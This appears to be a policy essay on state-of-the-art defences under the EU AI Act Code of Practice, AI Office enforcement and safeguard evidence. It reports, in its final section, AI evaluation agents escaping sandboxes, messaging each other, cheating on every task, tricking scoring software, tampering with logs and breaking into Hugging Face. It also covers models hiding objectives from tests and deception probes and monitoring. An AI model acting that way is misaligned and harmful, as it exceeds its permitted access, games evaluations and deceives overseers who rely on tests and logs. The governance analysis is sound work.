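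Neither clause breaches the Code of Practice by itself. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU and California rules, has its own section on deciding whether systemic risk is acceptable. A signatory would run into difficulty if it weakened its safeguards after a competitor's release. OpenAI's test compares the change with a world that the competitor has already made more dangerous. Under Measure 4.2, OpenAI would still have to find that the risk from its own model was acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness does not reduce that risk.

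Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but it gives little reason to excuse one developer from them, since that would bring back the problem the rules were meant to solve.

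Providers in a small industry have another incentive to adopt safeguards slowly, even when none of them fears falling behind. Suppose there are ten providers and a better filter would cost each of them €20 million a year to run. If none adopts it, they save €200 million a year between them, and each can still say that it follows best practice. Once one provider adopts the filter and shows that it works, the other nine can no longer say this. They do not need to collude to prevent this, as long as each moves slowly. Competition law can punish collusion. In 2021, for example, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. But it can do much less about companies that are each slow on their own.

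The competitor clauses could make this worse. If one provider weakens its safeguards and two others do the same in response, ordinary practice falls, and a later defendant can cite the lower level. The code's definition of the state of the art offers some protection, because a filter that worked is still part of what is technically known after companies stop using it. The AI Office also receives a Model Report from every signatory, so it can notice when one has a safeguard that the others say is impossible.

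### "Nothing better existed"

This is the hypothetical provider's main claim, and it is true of the filter. Under the code's first recital, providers are expected to adopt "at least the state of the art" in many cases, and nobody can adopt a technique that doesn't exist yet. The provider could also argue from legality that if Article 55(1)(b) required more than anyone could do, the only safe course would be to stay out of the market, and a legislature that wanted that result should have written it plainly.

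But Measure 5.1 covers all safety mitigations, and filtering is only one of its examples. It also lists limiting access to vetted users and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in, neither of which needs new technology. The hypothetical provider could have offered the model's hacking abilities only to verified security firms for the first few months. To prove that nothing better existed, it would have to show that staged access would not have stopped the attacker either, perhaps because the attacker had stolen a vetted user's account.

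A provider can also delay release. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pause is only days old and does not show that a company could sustain a long one, but it makes it harder for a leading developer to claim that it had to release a model.

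The code's recital on the precautionary principle recognises the principle where scientific data are missing or poor, but its only stated consequence is that signatories should take account of trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. It does not require them to prove a model safe.

For a signatory, the argument fails because Measure 4.2 has no exception for risks that technology cannot yet reduce. A provider that never signed has a better but still modest chance. It can argue that the Act does not forbid releasing a model with the best mitigations available, but Article 55(1)(b) lists placing a model on the market as a source of risk.

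### "We ran the best tests, so the outcome is not our breach"

Most of the code's references to the state of the art concern evaluation, so a provider with excellent tests can cite the text in its defence. It can also point out that a risk estimate is a probability. Suppose the provider expected one successful attack in twenty years, as in the earlier example. If attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance of at least one success in the first six months is about 2.5%. That is unlikely for any one model, but a regulator watching several dozen such models should expect a successful attack on one of them in that time, even if every provider's estimate is right.

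A single attack does not prove that the provider assessed the risk badly. A second one in the same year would be much harder to explain, because on the provider's estimates the chance of two or more is only about one in 800. More likely, the provider underestimated the number of attempts or overestimated the filter. Under the code, even a near miss can be a ground for updating the Model Report, so an update may be due before any second attack.

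The quality of a provider's tests is harder to establish than the argument implies. The code gives some benchmarks, such as at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but leaves many choices open. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results difficult to compare. Evaluations have also focused on ordinary public release more than on other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users wider access. A provider can therefore run the best tests for one setting and still miss a risk in another.

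Martino Lena (2026) makes a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation, or when to stop testing, is a judgement about safety, yet nobody compels providers to disclose it as a decision. This is too strong for signatories to the code, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give this information to the AI Office on request. The criticism is fair for providers outside the code, and for what the public can see.

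This is the strongest of the six arguments against an accusation of poor testing. It is also useful evidence about the decision to release, as long as that decision followed from the results. The safety margin still applies, because if a provider tested thoroughly and then released the model with no margin, the testing would show only that it knew about the danger. Under Measure 4.1, the margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

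### "It was the state of the art on release day"

A company cannot use knowledge that does not yet exist, and a court that judges an old decision by new methods is judging with hindsight. The code's definition of best practice seems to allow for this, since it refers to "any given point in time". The provider could also argue that the release date is what counts, because its major assessment took place before release.

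That is wrong because the duties continue after release, throughout the model's life. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to assess their Safety and Security Framework at least every 12 months after release, or earlier if they have reasonable grounds to think it no longer works, for instance because a safeguard has become materially less effective. Measure 7.6 requires a new Model Report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. Its examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods.

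Suppose researchers publish the attacker's technique three months after the release, and the attack on the hospital comes two months later. The argument covers the first three months. For the other two, the provider must explain why it did not update its assessment "within a reasonable amount of time". That phrase leaves room to dispute whether a delay of eight weeks is too long, but probably not whether eight months is.

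These duties have two gaps. Signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but not if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. Attackers can improve even when the model has not changed, and an update then depends on the provider noticing the improvement. The code also lists better evaluation methods, but not better filters, as a reason to reopen the assessment. If a competitor launches a stronger filter and the risk from the older model was and remains acceptable, Measure 7.6 does not clearly require the provider to install it. Measure 1.3 requires the provider to keep its framework document at the state of the art, which creates some pressure to upgrade, but the document only has to describe mitigations at a high level.

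The defence is therefore sound for decisions made on release day, and it weakens with each month that the model stays on sale.

### "Our model is no more dangerous than others"

Two rules in the code make a company's duties depend on how its model compares with another. Appendix 2 lets a signatory treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model if it foresees no materially different route to harm and knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would make the risk materially greater. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

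The reference model must also either have gone through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the AI Office published the chapter in July 2025. Either way, there must be no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model's architecture and safeguards, which the code assumes it has for its own models. This requirement rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

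If the comparison succeeds, the signatory does not have to arrange independent external evaluations, update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. It must still decide whether the risk is acceptable. The invented provider's model is highly capable, so it would probably fail the benchmark condition unless the company had already assessed an equally capable model. If it did pass, the hospital attack could put these exemptions at risk by exposing an unacceptable risk in the reference model. The provider would then have six months to find another reference model or carry out everything it had skipped.

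The allowance for minor increases could cause gradual drift. If each of ten successive models scored 3% higher than the last and served as the reference for the next, the tenth would score 34% higher than the original. Drift is not inevitable, because the signatory would have to judge at every step that the risk had not materially increased. But the signatory could easily miss it by comparing each model only with its predecessor, so it would help if the AI Office also asked for a comparison with the original.

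Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. (A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run it.) The reason is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free alternative. The exemption is broader than Appendix 2 in one respect, because it does not require anyone to have found the downloadable model's risks acceptable, so one reckless release can remove the duty to secure every weaker model.

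The text does not support extending this reasoning to misuse, because the drafters put the exemption in Commitment 6 and left it out of Commitments 4 and 5. A provider might still argue that it need not maintain a strong filter if attackers can download a better model with no filter. That point may have some weight in a risk estimate, but a hosted model can be more dangerous than a downloadable one of equal ability, because the attacker needs no expensive hardware or technical skill to run it.

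A provider can use the comparison rules to justify less paperwork, fewer external tests and, for weaker models, less security, but not to defend releasing a model with an unacceptable risk.

### "A stronger safeguard would be disproportionate"

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and the code's third recital requires risk assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to systemic risk. The provider could reasonably argue that a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would have been disproportionate, because it might also have blocked hospital security staff looking for the same weaknesses to repair them. Another recital encourages methods that reduce a risk without sacrificing useful abilities, and recognises that such precision takes more effort.

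Proportionality also works against the provider, because a more serious risk justifies a heavier burden. The drafting history weakens the argument further. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included three parts of proportionality in its drafting principles, saying that a measure should be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for what it achieves. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three, but the final code's definition of "appropriate" keeps only "suitable and necessary". The general principle still binds the Commission, so the provider could rely on it in court, but the code no longer offers a ready-made argument that a necessary safeguard is too burdensome.

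The sensible use of proportionality is to choose between adequate measures. Suppose the provider could bring the risk within its criteria either by adding a new filter for €40 million or by restricting access at a cost of €5 million in lost sales. It may choose the cheaper measure, and the code's recital on innovation supports more efficient methods that are at least as safe. But it may not reject both measures and release the model with the risk unchanged.

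Records made before the release matter more for this argument than for any other, because a provider can easily invent an excuse about cost afterwards. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

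### How the wording changed during drafting

The drafters loosened some provisions that matter to these arguments and tightened others. The second draft included key performance indicators, meant to track whether signatories had carried out each measure. The third draft, of March 2025, replaced them with fuller reporting, which left fewer fixed criteria for checking a provider's account. The main commitments changed again before July.

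| Subject | Third draft | Final code | Effect on a provider's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Comparing the risk with the criteria helps to "inform" the decision | Signatories decide "based on" whether the risk is acceptable | Harder to release despite an unfavourable result |
| Safety mitigations | Proportionate and state-of-the-art; reduce risk to acceptable levels, and further as appropriate | Appropriate, to ensure that the risk is acceptable | Having the best filter counts for less, but so does the possibility of reducing an acceptable risk further |
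| Protection against theft | At least level 3 on a security scale devised by the research organisation RAND, or equivalent | An "adequate" level, with a goal that the signatory defines | Easier to defend weaker security |
| Matters the code omits | Missing measures do not absolve providers of their duty to address systemic risk | No equivalent recital in the safety chapter; purposive interpretation instead | Little change, because the duty in the Act remains |

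The change to the security commitment is smaller than it looks in the table. The signatory's goal must still cover at least outside attackers without state backing, described in the glossary as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The signatory has more freedom over how far to go beyond that minimum.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, said some provisions were inflexible and went beyond what the Act requires. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, complained in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the same draft had "severely diminished" the general commitments on transparency. The change to the release decision matters most for the six arguments. Under the third draft, a provider could have said that it had considered an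 unfavourable result and released the model for other reasons, but the final Measure 4.2 removes that answer.

### The case for protecting good-faith compliance

Rejecting all six arguments outright would have drawbacks. A provider needs months to build and test a safeguard, and it cannot plan if any new research paper could put it in breach of rules it previously met. The lobbying paper makes the related point that requirements of little value take time away from managing risk. It is reasonable to make some allowance for a company that followed the best advice available when it acted.

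A more serious concern is that companies may be less willing to publish their improvements. A company that describes a better filter gives regulators evidence against its own older models that lack it, and gives the same evidence to anyone accusing a competitor. Its lawyers may well advise it to keep quiet. Other developers would then learn more slowly, and the publicly known state of the art would lag behind what the best company could do. A strict rule could therefore cause the same stagnation as a lenient one.

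These are reasons to protect providers from punishment, but not to let a dangerous model stay on sale. The Commission could take good faith into account when deciding whether a provider was negligent and how large a fine should be, and still require it to restrict or withdraw the model once the risk proved unacceptable. The invented provider would then have little to fear for publishing its research or missing an attack that nobody could have foreseen. Unlike a complete defence, this approach would also give the provider a reason to look for a better filter, because it would lose the revenue from the model until it made the model safe.

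## Who decides what is state of the art, and whether it is enough for the risk

A provider that says nothing better than its own filter existed is making a claim about the entire field, and the Code of Practice does not settle who should check that claim. The provider knows its filter best but obviously benefits if the claim is accepted. The AI Office has no such interest, but it has to judge techniques that may be known only to a competitor.

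In an April 2026 memo, Eder and colleagues proposed a way to settle such claims. The memo is joint work by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It deals with what counts as state of the art. Whether the state of the art is good enough for a particular risk is a separate decision, which the code leaves initially to the provider.

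### Moving the judgement away from providers

The code places the state of the art "beyond" best practice, but the two terms would mean the same thing if providers' acceptance decided both. Eder and colleagues therefore conclude that a wider group, including academics, civil society organisations and independent specialists, must validate claims about the state of the art. In their view, anyone, including a provider, can advance the state of the art with robust evidence, such as peer review, an independent team reproducing the result, or expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates.

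The wording alone does not prove this. "Beyond" may only mean more advanced, in which case a technique that one company uses but its competitors have not yet accepted would qualify even if no outsider had examined it. A better argument is that providers that would each have to pay for a stronger filter share an incentive to doubt that it works, while outside researchers do not. But outsiders often lack access to the most advanced models, and those who have it usually depend on the companies for it.

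The memo proposes three criteria for deciding whether a measure is state of the art. The first is availability, which means that providers can technically adopt the measure. Partial disclosure of the measure may be enough where full details would help attackers. The second is proportionality, which requires the best achievable trade-off between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost. The third is verifiability, which means that people other than the provider can check the claim. This requires clear documentation and, if the claim rests on experiments, reproducible results.

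The process for applying these criteria has three steps. First, monitoring identifies risks for which current measures are missing or may be inadequate. Anyone, including companies and academics, can then work on those gaps and send evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office assesses whether a proposed measure meets the criteria and announces the result. If necessary, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, helps with the assessment. The idea is not new, as the EU already has an official process for determining the best techniques for limiting industrial emissions.

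Eder and colleagues recommend that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness, open secure channels for evidence, let the Scientific Panel give opinions on disputed claims, and regularly consult existing networks of researchers and evaluators. They also want it to keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) also finds that the code gives companies too little help in turning its requirements into effective risk management. The European Commission has since published a report on one part of the code, the division of responsibility for risk within a company. The report draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. A checklist for misuse filters would be harder to write, because no older industry has decades of experience with them.

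With a register, the hypothetical provider could no longer claim not to have known about a listed measure, and the Commission could more easily show that the provider had fair warning of what the law required. If the provider's own filter were on the list, it could cite the listing, which would be better evidence than its own word.

The risk is that people start treating the register as complete. The AI Office might well need more than two months to assess a new filter like the university prototype described earlier, and the provider would point out that the filter was not in the register. Under the code's definition, a missing entry could not be conclusive, but a court might still find it persuasive. The AI Office could reduce this risk by listing claims as pending from the day it receives them.

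### Testing the criteria on a deception probe

Linear probes, a safeguard researchers have already tested, show how the criteria might work. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while the model produces an answer. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments that used such probes to detect strategically deceptive answers. In realistic scenarios where a model was concealing something, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones.

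The probe seems to meet the availability criterion. A provider has full access to its own model's internals, and the probe is small compared with the model it reads. The provider would need examples of honest and deceptive answers to train the probe, and a probe trained on staged deception may be worse at detecting real deception.

Whether the probe is proportionate depends on how the provider uses it. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of these but also flag about 100,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Reading every flagged answer would be a huge burden on staff. In a test of 2,000 answers before release, the same error rate would produce about 20 false alarms, which one person could check in a morning. The probe could therefore be state of the art for testing a model but unsuitable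 for monitoring its everyday use, so a register would have to list uses as well as techniques.

Verifiability is the hardest criterion for the probe to meet. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the experiments required access to the model's parameters and internal activity, and to test data kept separate from the training data, which independent verifiers do not have under current rules. Researchers can repeat the experiment on a model that anyone can download, which would support the general claim that probes work, but they cannot confirm that a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers from a closed commercial model unless its provider gives them access. A provider could therefore keep a burdensome technique off the register by refusing access and then objecting that nobody had verified it. The AI Office should give little weight to that objection when the provider's own refusal prevented verification.

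### Whether "availability" lets the defence back in

If a measure must be feasible to count as state of the art, no provider can fall behind the state of the art by failing to use something that does not exist. "Nothing better existed" would then, if true, fully answer an accusation that the provider's evaluation methods were not state of the art. It would not answer an accusation under Commitment 4, which concerns the remaining risk. The memo's criteria are for ranking measures, and using the best one does not give a provider permission to release a model.

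The criterion also leaves open who must be able to adopt the measure. A filter that doubles the computing cost of every answer may be feasible for the largest provider but bankrupt the smallest. If a measure counts as available once a single provider can run it, the strongest company sets the standard. If the typical provider must be able to run it, the standard rises more slowly and stays closer to best practice. The first reading better fits the code's word "forefront", and the proportionality criterion can protect smaller companies. Secrecy raises a similar problem. If a competitor had a better filter but disclosed too little for others to copy it, the invented provider could truthfully say that the filter was unavailable to it.

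A more basic weakness is that the three criteria set no minimum level of effectiveness. A filter that stops 60% of attacks could be feasible, worth its cost and independently verified. If nothing else stopped more, it would be state of the art, although 40% of attacks would still succeed. The monitoring step could help, because it is meant to find areas where current measures may be inadequate. The register would be more useful if it could also record when no adequate measure is known for a risk. If a provider cited such an entry to prove that it had done its best, the Commission would have reason to ask why it released the model at all.

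### How much testing a regulator can demand

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, does include a minimum level of effectiveness, but for tests of a model's risks, not for safeguards. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity, so the article is a guide to how the regulator's own experts think, not an official position.

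They apply the three parts of proportionality to any evaluation that a regulator might require. An evaluation is suitable only if it provides a minimum amount of useful information about the risk, so it should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate closely to the risk and follow sound measurement practice. It is necessary only if no alternative is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the provider's business. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

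Their worked example concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three test methods they compare, shows the model the sections of code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success on the test reveals little. BountyBench is closer to the way security professionals work and requires the tester to set up several systems. CyberGym appears to cost the most, but its results are more reliable because it covers a larger and more varied set of flaws. None of the methods is redundant, because each offers something that the other two cannot provide with less effort. A regulator could start with the cheap test and demand the expensive ones if the results were inconclusive or suggested a higher risk.

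For the hypothetical provider, this procedure would soon lead to the expensive tests, because a model that can break into a hospital's network would probably pass the screening test easily. The provider could object to the cost, but Mougan and colleagues measure burden relative to a company's size and consider how far the company caused its own constraints. A company that announced a launch date before planning its tests would have a weak case for claiming it lacked time. EU courts also give regulators some discretion when a decision requires a complex technical assessment, so the AI Office's choice of test would be difficult to overturn.

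The approach is less precise than its three questions suggest. Evaluations have no common scale for the information they provide, and one test may be more realistic while another is more reliable. The article acknowledges that someone must then make a normative judgement about which difference matters. Still, the approach gives the provider and the regulator a sensible order for arguing over the questions, and the same order would suit safeguards. A filter too weak to make a dangerous model safe would fail the first question, before anyone compared its cost with that of other filters.

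### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws increasingly call for evidence of properties that behavioural tests cannot verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever it recognises a test gives the same answers as a model that never had the objective, so running more such tests would not distinguish the two. The alternative is to examine the model's internals, for instance with probes, but they think those methods are not yet mature enough to provide the missing evidence on their own.

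They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, asking what access to a model each one's evidence requires and what access independent verifiers really have. For Article 55 of the AI Act, they judged that supervised access to the inside of models could close part of the gap. They acknowledge that such ratings involve judgement, and Article 55 is less demanding than their argument implies. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. A provider that cannot rule one out could still comply, for example by limiting what the model can do unsupervised. But if its case for release depends on the model having no hidden objective, good behaviour in tests is weak support.

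The invented provider is in a better position with its filter, because a tester can see whether a request gets through. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If these were a random sample of what attackers will try, the provider could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about one in 1,000. But attackers look for methods the testers missed, and the statistical limit does not apply to those. The hospital attack used such a method, so the 3,000 failed attempts would be poor evidence about that attack, even though they would be good evidence of the filter's strength against known ones.

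### How far the best safeguards reduce risk

The available evidence suggests that safeguards have improved a great deal, but it does not establish how much harm they prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited", and that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, adds that technical safeguards still have significant limitations and that misuse is especially hard to prevent with models whose parameters anyone can download.

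The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides more specific figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts found weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model they tested, but the effort required differed greatly. They needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. This roughly fortyfold increase would deter many casual attackers. However, the longer time is still less than one working day for a skilled team, and an attacker who finds a method can share it with people who have no skill. The figures compare only two models and measure effort, not harm, so we cannot tell from them how many attacks the better safeguards would stop.

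Safeguards can also look more effective than they are when a model is not yet capable of much harm. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models.

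METR described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version of the review also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review concerns misalignment, not misuse, so it is not direct evidence about filters. It still matters for the state-of-the-art defence because Anthropic is a leading developer whose safeguards are presumably among the best in use. If the risk is low mainly because the model cannot yet do much damage, the same safeguards may be inadequate for the next model.

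### A filter that stays the best while the risk grows

This example uses invented numbers to separate the quality of a filter from the size of the risk. A provider's filter blocks 99.9% of serious attempts at misuse in each of three years. Its nearest competitor never blocks more than 99.5%. Meanwhile, the provider releases more capable models, and more people use them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
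|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Attempts that get past the filter | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of these that lead to a successful attack | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.02 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Average damage per successful attack | €5 million | €20 million | €50 million |
| Expected damage | €100,000 | €10 million | €300 million |

The expected damage rises 3,000-fold while the filter remains the best in the industry. Greater use accounts for a factor of 20, and the model's greater capabilities account for the other factor of 150, because an attacker who gets through is more likely to succeed and does more damage. If the provider improved its filter to 99.99% in the third year, expected damage would fall to €30 million, still 300 times the figure for the first year. To bring it back to €100,000 through filtering alone, the filter would have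 to let through only one attempt in three million.

The provider could reply that the benefits have grown too. Twenty times as many people may be using the model for useful work, and hospitals may be using it to repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit. If so, the third and fifth rows of the table would rise more slowly. These points bear on whether the risk is acceptable, and the provider would need to support them with evidence. They would not change the filter's rank among other filters, which is the same in all three years.

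Experts on filters can estimate how many attempts will get through, but they cannot settle whether the filters are good enough, because how much expected damage the public should tolerate in return for a useful model is partly a political question. In established risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an organisation usually sets criteria for acceptable risk first, then analyses the risk, compares it with the criteria and reduces it until it is acceptable. The state of the art helps the organisation analyse and reduce the risk, but it does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

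They also find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes quickly. This limits what the proposed register could do. A public entry would put pressure on companies that have failed to act where experts agree, but when experts disagree, the AI Office would have to choose a side or leave the entry open.

### What the AI Office can check

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had legal powers to check a provider's account. It can demand documents, test a provider's models, order the provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and fine it (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

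Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through technical means, including source code. This could give it the access that outside researchers lack to verify a probe. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also order further mitigations for a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the AI Office lacks the staff to run good evaluations, the Commission may therefore be unable to order these mitigations.

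The AI Office is small but growing. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two most relevant units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had 71 people between them when enforcement began. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a different breakdown, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave in a parliamentary reply. She said the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. If the code's drafters were right that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter, the safety unit has roughly three to eight people for each company.

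Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strict enforcement, considers this too few. It recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the new posts were all additional and filled, the two units would have about 111 people by the end of 2027, not all of whom would work on these models. The Scientific Panel's 60 members advise the AI Office but do not replace its inspectors.

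The Commission's first information requests, in August 2026, covered several matters that bear on a state-of-the-art defence. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's interests included how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

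The AI Office can ask several companies the same questions and compare their answers. If one provider said that a certain kind of misuse was impossible to monitor and another described how it monitored it, the first would have trouble claiming that nothing better existed. The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about security incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It was still assessing the replies in early December, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

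Companies still supply the written answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. In the invented case, the AI Office could ask for the comparison of filters that the provider made before release and its estimate of how many people would attack the model. It could then have its own experts attack the filter. The estimate would be harder to check, because only the provider has the usage records, but the AI Office could ask for those too.

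Outside evaluators could do part of this work, provided they are competent and independent of the company they assess. The AI Office is developing a system to score them on both, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Financial independence matters especially when evaluators are trying to break a safeguard, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same provider has a reason to stop trying once the safeguard has held for a few days.

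## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as a test of the defence

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were running as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools with little human direction. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and California has since sued OpenAI. The case raises many of the same questions as the invented hospital attack, but the provider in that example had the best filter running, whereas OpenAI had deliberately switched its filters off.

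### How the agents got out

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym evaluation in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it left out the filters used in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave one another messages, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They used login details they found exposed online to enter part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

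A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigation concentrated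 on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as the incident, so it provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. The most detailed public evidence on that question is OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access at around this time |
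| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff traced an alert to the evaluation and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, after taking administrator control of it in June | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
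| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

### What OpenAI said about its safeguards and what it changed

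OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and its signature of the Code of Practice concern the company's general risk management and do not show that it contained these particular tests well.

The technical report defends the test environment as a balance between security and usefulness, given the threat as OpenAI then understood it. It also stresses that OpenAI's products are better protected than its experiments. When OpenAI ran the evaluation with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product, in preliminary trials after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also used records of the intrusion to test its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

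OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment, required stronger sandboxes and began adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

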